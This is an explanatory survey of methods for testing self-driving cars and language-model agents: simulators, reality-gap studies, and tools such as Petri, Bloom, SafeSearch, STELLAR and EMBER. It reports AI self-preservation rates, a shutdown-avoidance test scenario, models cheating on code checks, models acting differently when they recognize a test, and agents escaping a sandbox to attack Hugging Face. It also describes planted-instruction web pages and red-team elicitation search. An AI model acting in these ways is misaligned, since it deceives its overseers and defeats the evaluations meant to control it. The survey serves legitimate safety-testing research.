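Conventional simulators need a program for everything that moves and a digital model of everything visible. Some newer simulators instead reconstruct a recorded street from sensor data, but the images degrade when the tested car strays too far from the recorded route. NVIDIA says it developed OmniDreams partly because of this dependence on recorded data. OmniDreams is a *world model*, which generates each new image from earlier images and the car's actions.

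Waymo (2026) describes a world model that produces camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements). Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and other traffic, or set the weather by describing it in words. The model builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo has published example videos but no figures on how often its driving system behaves the same way in the generated world as on the road.

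In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers trained a video model to predict what four cameras would see after each planned robot-arm movement. An image editor could add new objects to the starting picture. When compared with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, the video model accurately ranked eight versions of the robot's control system on ordinary tasks, but its predicted success rates were too low.

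The researchers also searched for unsafe behavior. In the simulator, an arm told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and another closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both behaviors recurred when the researchers staged the scenes with real props. These are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the predicted failures would recur. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and in some, objects appeared from nowhere.

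A robot can fail equally often in a world model and in reality but for different reasons, for example by dropping an object in one and reaching for the wrong object in the other. A tester could then fix the wrong problem even though the world model predicted the success rate correctly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares not only success rates but also how often each type of error occurs and at which stage of the task.

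### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Even a realistic scenario can be too hard for any driver. In the van example, suppose the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, has 1 metre to go to the car's path and pauses there for 2 seconds. The driver needs 1 second to react and then brakes at 6.5 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs

v + v² / (2 × 6.5)

metres to stop, which is 28.7 metres at 50 km/h and 13.7 metres at 30 km/h.

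| Pedestrian comes into view at | Car's speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 50 km/h | The car passes before the pedestrian reaches its path |
| 20 m | 50 km/h | The car hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h |
| 20 m | 30 km/h | The car stops about 6 m short |
| 40 m | 50 km/h | The car stops about 11 m short |

The crash at 20 metres is unavoidable for a driver who approaches at 50 km/h, but not for one who slows to 30 km/h before passing the van. So the crash counts as avoidable only if a careful driver would slow down in advance. Testers who discard every unavoidable crash would miss defects such as a failure to brake, which makes the car hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h instead of 38.

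*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) classified generated scenarios by whether the accident was avoidable. Later studies distinguish avoidable from unavoidable accidents in different ways.

**A formula.** Ghazal and colleagues check the last two seconds before the impact. They call a crash avoidable if, at any moment they sample, the car has at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

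v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

metres. By this measure, about 60% of the crashes their system found were avoidable. The share was 40% in one experimental setup and 80% in the other, which used a different speed policy for the tested car.

The formula is quick to compute, but it leaves out reaction time and what the driver can see. At 50 km/h it requires 16.3 metres. In the crash at 20 metres, a car that doesn't brake is 27.8 metres away two seconds before the impact. The pedestrian is still behind the van at that point, so the road ahead is clear and the crash counts as avoidable under the formula. Ghazal and colleagues describe the measure as weak evidence of a correctable weakness.

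*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reruns each scenario in a simulator with an expert controller driving the car. If the expert survives, the scenario counts as solvable, because the run proves that an escape exists in the simulator. If the expert crashes, a better driver might still have escaped. Seyam and colleagues' search for escape routes has the same weakness, because failing to find a route does not prove that none exists.

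Xiao and colleagues assign responsibility for a crash using the "careful and competent driver" from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. They keep the attacker's path fixed and replace the tested system with a model of this driver. The model follows the car's original path but brakes according to set rules. If it avoids the crash, they hold the tested system responsible.

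They applied this test to crashes from four generators. The table also shows how much of each attacker's movement broke the physical limits.

| Generator | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Time steps with infeasible movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The reference driver also crashed in about 93% of the encounters STRIVE generated, so counting crashes in those encounters would reveal little about the tested system.

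The result depends on the choice of reference driver. Two other models avoided the crash in 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS cases, and all three models avoided it in 73.8%. At roundabouts, the main model avoided only 57.5% of crashes, partly because it can brake but not steer. The attacker's fixed path may also make crashes too easy to avoid. The attacker learned to hit the tested car through reinforcement learning, and if the reference driver brakes earlier, the attacker still drives to where the tested car would have been.

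Xiao and colleagues tested only encounters between vehicles. To test the case of the pedestrian behind the van, someone would first have to specify how early a careful driver slows down near parked vehicles.

### From simulation to the track

The *reality gap*, the difference between simulated and real behavior, can mislead testers in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls it *false confidence* when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a *false alarm* when it fails only in simulation.

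In an early experiment, Fremont, Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They built a digital copy of a California test track and simulated 1,294 versions of the hesitant pedestrian scenario. The tested car used Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, and its center had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The car violated this requirement in about 2% of the simulations.

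They then ran seven of the scenarios on the real track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform:

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Violations on the track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violated | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Satisfied | 5 | 15 | 1 |

If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, a split at least this strong in the expected direction would occur less than 1% of the time. But the eight runs came from only two scenarios, so the experiment gives little information about how often other simulated failures would recur on the track.

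Individual runs also varied widely. One scenario with a minimum distance of 4.78 metres in simulation gave minimum distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres on the track. Part of the variation came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But five identical simulations of the same test also produced different paths. The simulator was deterministic, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

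The failures also had different causes. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, it switched back and forth between yielding and passing, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The tested version of Apollo dates from January 2019, so these failures are not evidence of how current systems behave.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) made a more controlled comparison with a small-scale car on indoor courses. They tested an end-to-end system that used a camera and a modular system that used lidar and had separate programs for detecting obstacles, planning and steering. They also tried *mixed reality*, in which a real car drives while a computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows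 the number of failed runs where the results differed.

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation produced false confidence in two cases and false alarms in the other. When given the obstacles' true positions, the modular system passed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so its real-world failures came from errors in detecting obstacles. The simulated sensors were too good to reproduce those errors.

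Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in all three cases. But every run still needs a physical car, a room and real time, so a search that needs hundreds of simulations can't easily use mixed reality throughout. A tester could search in simulation and use mixed reality to check the most important results.

The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the test. Engineers from several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for sensors or hardware timing. In the van example, a simple simulator could show whether the car brakes soon enough after detecting the pedestrian. Testing whether the car detects a half-hidden pedestrian in low light would require realistic images.

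There is still little direct evidence on whether failures found in simulation recur in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review covered 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compared sensor data or perception. More realistic images may not change how a car behaves, but a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time. The reviewers call for benchmarks that run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

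Such benchmarks would have to include scenarios that the system passes in simulation. A tester who takes only simulated failures to the track can learn which of them don't happen there, but can't find failures that the simulation missed. In one scenario from the 2020 experiment, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but had a near miss at 1.94 metres on the track. The researchers found this only because they had also chosen scenarios that the car passed in simulation.

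## Building test environments for language-model agents

Unlike a simulated street, a test environment for an email agent doesn't have to imitate physics or sensors, because the agent only reads and writes text. The hard part is imitating whatever responds to the agent, especially people and any services, such as banks, that the test must not contact.

A language-model agent works in a closed loop, reading each response from the environment as text. Most environment parameters are therefore pieces of text, and later pieces have to be consistent with earlier ones.

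| Part of the environment | What a tester can vary | What must stay consistent during a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Request, tone, persistence, changes of mind | What the user wants and already knows |
| Tools | Results, delays, error messages | Effects of earlier calls, so that a deleted file stays deleted |
| Files and databases | Names, size, contents, irrelevant material | Totals, dates and cross-references |
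| Web pages | Number, reliability, hidden instructions | The contents of a page when the agent opens it again |
| Other agents | Number, goals, messages | What each agent has seen and promised |

The system under test includes the harness and the system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions to the model. A tester who invents a new system prompt and new tools is therefore testing a different system, even if the model is the same.

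### Sandboxes and emulated tools

A *sandbox* is a closed-off computer environment with working software. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a benchmark that runs in a sandbox and gives an agent 29 tools and at most 20 steps per task. A program fills in new file names, texts and database records for every trial, so a model cannot pass by remembering earlier answers. Some tasks contain traps. In one, the agent must create two files in a directory, but the instructions don't mention that the directory doesn't exist yet. In another, the answer requires three of the six tables in a database, and the agent has to work out which.

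Because the commands really run, the sandbox stays consistent without extra effort. A directory that the agent creates in step 2 is still there in step 15. But someone has to build each environment by hand, including working copies of any outside service the agent needs.

Testers can also replace the model and keep everything around it. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) do this in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns prepared responses, so that a test of the surrounding software gives the same result every time. A mock could also serve as the always-wrong classifier in compositional falsification. If a scripted model tries to delete emails in every turn and the harness blocks each attempt until the user approves, the real model's mistakes cannot cause emails to be deleted without approval.

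When testers cannot copy a service, they can use a language model to simulate its responses. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, gave a model the tool's description and the agent's call, and the model wrote what the tool might have returned. Testers can use this method to test an agent on a simulated bank account or door lock. But the simulated responses must stay consistent with one another throughout a run. If each response had a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier one, 26% of runs with 30 tool calls would contain a contradiction, as would 87% of runs with 200 calls.

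### Petri and Bloom

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to play both the user and the tools. Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The handover coincided with the release of version 3. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how a test, or audit, proceeds:

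1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation to test.
2. A model called the *auditor* writes a system prompt, invents tools and sends the first user message.
3. The *target*, the model under test, replies or calls a tool. No code runs, and the auditor writes the tool's result.
4. The exchange continues until the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, citing numbered messages as evidence.

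According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions and stops after 30 turns by default.

The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation. In one built-in seed, it plays a person at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor has a record of the abandoned branch. Because the auditor can retry until the target gives in, it may show that a failure is possible, but the share of audits that end in failure is not the rate users would experience.

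Petri's judge scores the audit as well as the target. The audit scores cover whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and how realistic the setup was. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores before trusting the target's scores.

In a standard audit, the system prompt and tools are made up, so the target differs from the system a company would deploy. The add-on Dish runs the target inside a real harness, such as the coding tool Claude Code, with that harness's system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still writes most tool results, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains. The auditor also replaces details of the test computer that would contradict the scenario, such as the name of the working directory.

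Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, measures how often a target shows one chosen behavior. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a language model studies a description of the behavior, writes scenarios likely to bring it out, plays the user and tools in each one, and judges the transcripts. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom doesn't go back to try again, so its runs are easier to count than Petri's. The current version runs on Petri's auditor software and includes 20 ready-made behaviors, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

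To validate the original version of Bloom, Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary Claude models with copies that had secret instructions to behave oddly, such as to flatter users or defend inanimate objects. They tested ten such quirks, with 50 runs per model and three repetitions. Bloom clearly separated the two models for nine of them. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

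The experiment shows that Bloom can detect a difference between two models, but not that an elicitation rate of 20% means users would see the behavior in 20% of conversations, since a model wrote the scenarios to provoke it. The rate also depends on which model plays the user. For the quirk of growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, the average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and by about 6 points when other models did.

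### How SafeSearch generates a test

Auditors improvise, so two targets rarely face the same test. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, instead prepare each test in advance. They study agents that search the web, and ask what happens when an ordinary question brings up one unreliable page among genuine results. Their generator works in six steps (the car seat is an invented example):

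1. The tester describes a risk, such as misinformation, hidden advertising or instructions planted in a web page.
2. A language model thinks of a realistic situation in which a user might meet this risk. For example, a parent asks whether a child's car seat is under recall.
3. The model decides what should go wrong and what kind of page could cause it. A page might claim that the manufacturer has withdrawn the recall, so that the agent tells the parent the seat is safe. The supposed event must be more recent than the agent's training data, which means that the agent can't rely on memory.
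4. The model lists the facts that the page must contain and writes a checklist for the judge, with questions such as "Does the answer say that the recall no longer applies?"
5. A baseline agent answers the question with the manipulated page among its search results. If the bad outcome does not occur, the generator discards the test, because the outcome may be unattainable.
6. The baseline agent answers again with only genuine results. If the bad outcome occurs anyway, the generator discards the test, because the page is not the cause.

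Steps 5 and 6 follow the logic of compositional falsification. The manipulated page takes the place of the always-wrong classifier, and the genuine results take the place of the perfect one. Without step 5, an agent could get a good score on tests that no agent would fail. But step 5 also removes any page that would fool other agents but not the baseline agent. Because agents vary from run to run, it can remove good tests by chance too. If a page fools the baseline agent 30% of the time, a single trial has a 70% chance of discarding it.

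Dong and colleagues kept 60 tests for each of five risks and ran them on 17 language models in three agent designs. They added the page only to the first search's results, so an agent could search again and reconsider. The worst result was a bad outcome in 90.5% of tests, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest design, where the model receives the results of one search for the user's exact words.

That figure applies only when the agent sees the page. In a sample of 8,933 highly ranked real search results, Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites, and few of those would contain a false claim that matters to the user's question. The probability of failure in actual use depends on how often such pages appear, which the 300 tests don't measure.

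### Judging a run

The most reliable judge is often a *state check*, a short program that inspects the environment after the run to see, for example, whether the flight reservation exists or a file contains the right number. Roig's benchmark grades only these outcomes, not how the agent reached them. A state check misses harm that leaves no trace in the environment, such as an agent reading a private file it had no reason to open. For those cases, Kohl and colleagues apply automatic checks to the record of the run. One such check could require an approval before every deletion.

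It is hard to write a program that decides whether an answer was misleading or whether an agent flattered its user. A checklist like SafeSearch's breaks such a question into narrower ones, which a language model can answer for thousands of runs. Gupta and colleagues consider model judges less suitable for facts such as whether code works or whether an agent completed its task, which the judge may be unable to determine from the transcript.

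Human review is slower but can reveal failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Roig read 900 runs by hand without fixed categories. Recurring failures included guessing a database's structure instead of inspecting it, and substituting a similar item without saying so when the agent couldn't find the requested one.

People also have to check the model judges. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and measured how closely each judge's ranking matched theirs, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. The weakest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.23, according to Anthropic. The researchers had refined the judges' instructions by studying the two best models' mistakes, which probably gave those models an advantage.

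A judge that works well when failures are common can be almost useless when they are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs truly fail, and a judge flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real failures | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No failure | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

About 100 of the 110 flags are false. In general, if a share r of runs fail, and the judge flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the other runs, then the share of flags that are correct is

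r · s / (r · s + (1 − r) · f)

With 1,000 real failures instead of 10, the same judge would raise about 90 false flags among 1,090, or 8%.

Agreement with human reviewers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge handles rare failures. Dong and colleagues report agreement of over 95% for their checklist judge, but in tests where bad outcomes were common. In the example with 10 failures, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time. Testers need separate figures for false flags and missed failures, and 40 transcripts are too few to provide them. Even if all 40 were free of failures, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of failure-free transcripts would have a 13% chance of flagging none of them.

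Reading 110 flagged runs is still far less work than reading 10,000. A second judge with the same error rate would cut the false flags from 100 to about 1 if the two judges' errors were independent. However, two language models may well misread the same transcript in the same way.

Missed failures are harder to find. If the judge missed 3 of the 10 failures, a person who read 100 random unflagged runs would have about a 3% chance of seeing one. A state check avoids this problem because it can cover all 10,000 runs with little computation.

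### Models that recognize a test

Judges can assess only what the agent did during the test, and an agent that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given the internal signals of any of six models, could tell a test prompt from an ordinary one in more than 70% of pairs. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but it doesn't show that they act on it. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

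Of the 16 models in Bloom's results, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly expressed suspicion that they were being tested. The three Claude models also had rates near zero for sabotage and for encouraging users' delusions. On self-preservation, Opus 4.5 had a rate of 10%, compared with 85% for the older Opus 4.1. This improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Recognition does not guarantee good behavior, since Grok 4's rates on the four behaviors tested ranged from 43% to 70%.

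Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some come from a badly built environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tool results that contradict each other. Others come from the task itself, for instance when an agent has unusual authority and a tempting opportunity to abuse it. Testers can remove the first kind, but they often can't remove the second without also removing the situation they want to test.

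Anthropic rewrote its seeds with more concrete background and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages before the target sees them. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the suspicion expressed in the models' reasoning by a median of 47.3%, though unexpressed suspicion may have fallen by less. In the current version of Petri, the filter is off by default.

To make the tests more natural, Anthropic placed opportunities for misconduct later in the run and surrounded them with routine material. As a side effect, some models didn't notice the opportunities, and several models then took fewer unrequested actions. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were safer.

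In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism without relying on what the target said. They showed a judge one transcript from a test and one from real use and asked which was the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose wrongly 50% of the time. In their tests, the target had to repair a program that could never pass its checks, and the user told it not to change the checks.

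The judge mistook standard Petri transcripts for real ones in 4.6% of comparisons. When the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%, and the judge described the environment as "too clean" less often. The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But the judge still identified the test in about two-thirds of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it could not tell it was being tested.

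Real material helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In another scenario, the target learns that a new version is about to replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown. With real material alone, almost none of these transcripts passed as real. Rewriting the scenario raised the share that passed to 15.0%, and adding real material to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

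Some real conversations also look like tests. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that real users had sent to chatbots, and about 1% of the replies included a suspicion that the request was a test. An agent's behavior when it suspects a test is therefore relevant to real use, but it doesn't show how the agent behaves without that suspicion.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested also complicates experiments that change one environment parameter at a time. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied parameters such as whether anyone oversees the agent's actions, and estimated how each change affected the odds that Claude 4.5 models mentioned a test. If adding oversight makes an agent both better behaved and more suspicious, the improvement could come from the oversight itself or from the suspicion. A tester has to measure both behavior and suspicion to separate the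 two explanations.

### Tools that behave implausibly

An emulator can mislead testers even if the agent doesn't suspect that its environment is emulated. Suppose an emulated tool reports that a backup exists, the agent deletes the original files, and the next result shows that there was never a backup. The judge would see a reckless deletion, but this is a false alarm because the emulator's inconsistency caused it.

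An emulator can also hide a real failure, and this error is harder to notice. It might fill a mailbox with only 20 messages, too few to trigger the compaction that Summer Yue blames for her agent's deletions. Gupta and colleagues likewise warn that Bloom cannot capture behavior that depends on the actual effects of commands or on real people.

A richer environment can make contradictions more likely. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real program code, inconsistent tool results came up slightly more often in their judge's assessments. They think the larger environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes using a separate program to prepare the files, system prompt, tools and a plan for the auditor before the run begins, so that less has to be improvised.

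Testers can also use ordinary software to store files, dates and account balances reliably, and a language model to write only the free text, such as emails from colleagues. SafeSearch similarly adds one invented page to genuine search results. If a failure turns up in a fully emulated environment, the tester can rebuild the scenario in a sandbox and run it again before reporting the failure.

### Isolating the test environment

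An emulated command cannot damage anything because no command runs, but a sandbox contains working software and so has to keep the agent from reaching outside systems. In August 2026, Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, described an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which this containment failed. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

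Test environments need to be isolated from the outside world and between runs, and the tester needs to check that they are. Anything two runs share is part of both environments, even if nobody listed it as a parameter. If agents in different runs exchange information, the runs are not independent, so 1,200 of them provide less evidence than 1,200 isolated runs, and a failure in one run may have started in another.

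OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and continuous monitoring of its research systems, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because within six months agents will be much better at finding holes in them. She wants developers to also work on removing models' motive to cheat on tests.

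## Searching for failures in language-model applications and agents

A tester looking for a braking failure can raise the car's speed by 1 mph and see whether robustness falls. Text can't be adjusted in such small, predictable steps, because changing one letter of a user's message may have no effect, reverse its meaning or turn it into nonsense. Many searches over text therefore vary a short list of *features*, such as the user's tone or the kind of restaurant they want, much as a search over throttle signals varies their control points. A language model then writes the actual message from these features.

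### STELLAR step by step

In January 2026, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, presented a search of this kind, developed at BMW and the Technical University of Munich. One of the systems they tested is an in-car assistant that recommends places to drive to. The search works as follows:

1. The testers choose the features. Content features include the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Style features include politeness, slang and how directly the user asks. Perturbations imitate hesitation and speech recognition errors, for example with missing words or words that sound alike.
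2. The program draws 20 random combinations of feature values and removes contradictions, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
3. A language model turns each combination into a request of at most 12 words. A polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
4. The assistant answers, and the program scores the answer.
5. The requests with the worst answers become parents of new ones. *Crossover* exchanges features between two parents, so an Italian restaurant and a German bar can produce a German restaurant and an Italian bar. *Mutation* changes single features at random.
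6. The program discards requests that are too similar to others and returns to step 3 until the time is up.

The navigation tests have 13 features with 11,664,000 possible combinations. At five seconds per test, trying each combination once would take about 675 days.

Each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the search looks for inputs that lower both. A language model scores the reply's wording, including whether it addresses the request and how wordy it is. A formula scores how well the recommended place matches the request, giving venue type double weight. Suppose a user asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4, and the assistant suggests a Chinese restaurant with that rating. The venue type earns 2 points, the rating 1 and the cuisine 0, for a score of 3/4, or 0.75. An answer fails only if one of its scores is below 0.75, so this answer passes on the second score. For the wrong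 cuisine to count as a failure, the tester would have to raise the threshold or give cuisine more weight.

Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 234,000 tests on three systems: language models that received harmful requests, a navigation assistant built on public data, and an industrial navigation assistant from BMW. They compared STELLAR with random sampling and with *combinatorial testing*, which tries to cover every combination of values for any four features. In the tests with harmful requests, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an older tool that works through feature combinations without using the results of previous tests. On average, STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as these methods.

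In the safety tests, 27% of STELLAR's requests to GPT-5-Chat and 80% of its requests to Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced a failure. Like Bloom's elicitation rates, these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure

A search that generates new tests from earlier failures tends to find similar failures. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures of Mistral 7B in the safety tests and found that random sampling covered 92% of the groups, while STELLAR covered 82%.

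Their follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), makes variety one of the goals. The program keeps an archive of failures and gives each new test an extra score for how much it differs in meaning from the nearest archived failure. It regularly replaces some of the worst-performing tests with new combinations. One version, STELLAR-D, draws the replacements at random, while the other, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

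The follow-up covers three case studies. The new one is on assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. The study includes five systems, eight language models and more than a million tests. The table shows results for systems built on GPT-4o. The first number is the average number of failures found in two hours. The number in brackets is the share of failure groups that each method reached, measured on equal-sized samples of failures.

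| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model given harmful requests | 216 (58%) | 114 (69%) | 79 (73%) | 77 (76%) |
| Navigation, public data | 47 (70%) | 42 (88%) | 22 (83%) | 22 (81%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 152 (95%) | 134 (98%) | 97 (96%) | 103 (95%) |
| Car controls, open source | 82 (42%) | 43 (44%) | 61 (21%) | 19 (49%) |

Guided search found more failures than random and combinatorial testing in nearly all of the 18 combinations of system and model. The diversity-seeking versions found fewer failures than plain STELLAR but more kinds of failure. The clearest exception is BMW's own car-control assistant, where guided search had no significant advantage with two of the three models. When that assistant used GPT-5, combinatorial testing found an average of 36 failures, random sampling 32 and STELLAR-DS 29.

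Averaged over all systems, STELLAR-DS and random sampling both reached 78% of the failure groups, so the additions in STELLAR-DS mainly restore variety that guided search had lost. But the comparison uses equal-sized samples of failures, so it measures variety per failure. A tester who keeps all 216 failures from the first row may see more kinds in total than one who keeps 77.

*Quality-diversity search* aims to build an archive of solutions that are each good and together diverse (Desell, 2026, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*). A common version divides the possible tests into a grid and keeps only the best test in each cell. For an email agent, the rows could be inbox sizes and the columns types of instruction. Each cell would hold the scenario that had made the agent fail most often, and the program would mutate these scenarios to fill or improve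 other cells.

Rainbow Teaming applied this idea to language models in 2024, using prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. *T-MAP* (2026) notes that such work focused on text and left failures across several tool calls largely unexplored. It uses an evolutionary search that takes the agent's trajectory into account.

### Following up on earlier answers

A fixed feature list limits a search to variations that somebody thought of in advance. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that doesn't use one. The program starts from questions in existing benchmarks, keeps a tree of the questions it has asked, and uses a language model to write follow-up questions. A *macro* step moves to a topic the search has covered little, and a *micro* step changes a detail of an earlier question to see whether the error persists.

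The program chooses which question to follow up using much the same rule that adaptive stress testing uses for random seeds, but with the share of wrong answers in place of the average reward. Suppose a branch contains 12 follow-ups and the exploration weight is 1. A question with 8 errors in 10 follow-ups scores 0.8 + √(log 12 / 10) = 1.30. A question with 1 error in 2 follow-ups scores 0.5 + √(log 12 / 2) = 1.61, so the program follows up that one next.

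On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced an error, depending on the benchmark it started from. For AutoDetect, an earlier tool, the range was 38% to 67%. PAIR, which rewrites a request until the model fails, eventually succeeded in about 90% to 99% of cases, but only 35% to 46% of its individual questions produced an error. A search's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

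ProbeLLM asks only questions with checkable answers, because a wrong reference answer would make a correct reply look like a failure. The question writer can run Python code or search the web to work out the right answer. ProbeLLM then groups the failures by the kind of mistake, and compares cases at the edge of each group with similar questions that the model answered correctly, which helps it describe where a weakness ends. However, for the five models that Huang and colleagues report on, 32% to 51% of the failures did not fit into any group.

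### Training a model to be the tester

STELLAR and ProbeLLM use language models without further training. Testers can also train a model, often called an *investigator*, to write messages that bring out a chosen behavior. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained investigators that send a single message. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reinforcement learning method called EMBER to extend the idea to whole conversations.

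EMBER has the investigator try several conversations from the same starting point. A program or a judge gives each one a reward r of 1 if the target model showed the behavior and 0 if it didn't. The training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If 2 of 8 conversations succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the successful ones get A = 1.73 and the others get A = −0.58. Training makes messages with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so these conversations give the investigator no training signal. Pass/fail scores cause the same problem when testers search for a car's first failure.

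In early versions, the investigator sent the same message at every turn. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition and had the investigator write a strategy before each message.

EMBER searched for three kinds of failure: giving up a correct answer when the user challenges it, failing to use information from earlier in the conversation, and complying with requests the model should refuse. After a few thousand queries to the target, its average success rates were 45%, 19% and 77% respectively. Fixed tests from existing conversation benchmarks found few or no failures, so they no longer caught problems that newer models still had. Models released within a year of one such benchmark, from February 2024, achieved nearly perfect scores on it.

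### Agents that use tools

Most of these methods have so far faced targets that only reply:

| Method | What it tested | Could the target change its environment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STELLAR | Single requests to chatbots and navigation assistants | No |
| STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS | The same, plus single requests to car-control assistants | Only in the car-control tests |
| Rainbow Teaming | Text prompts | No |
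| ProbeLLM | Single questions with checkable answers | No |
| EMBER | Conversations of several turns | No |
| T-MAP | Agents that make several tool calls | Yes |
| ProbeAgent | Agents that work in sandboxes | Yes |

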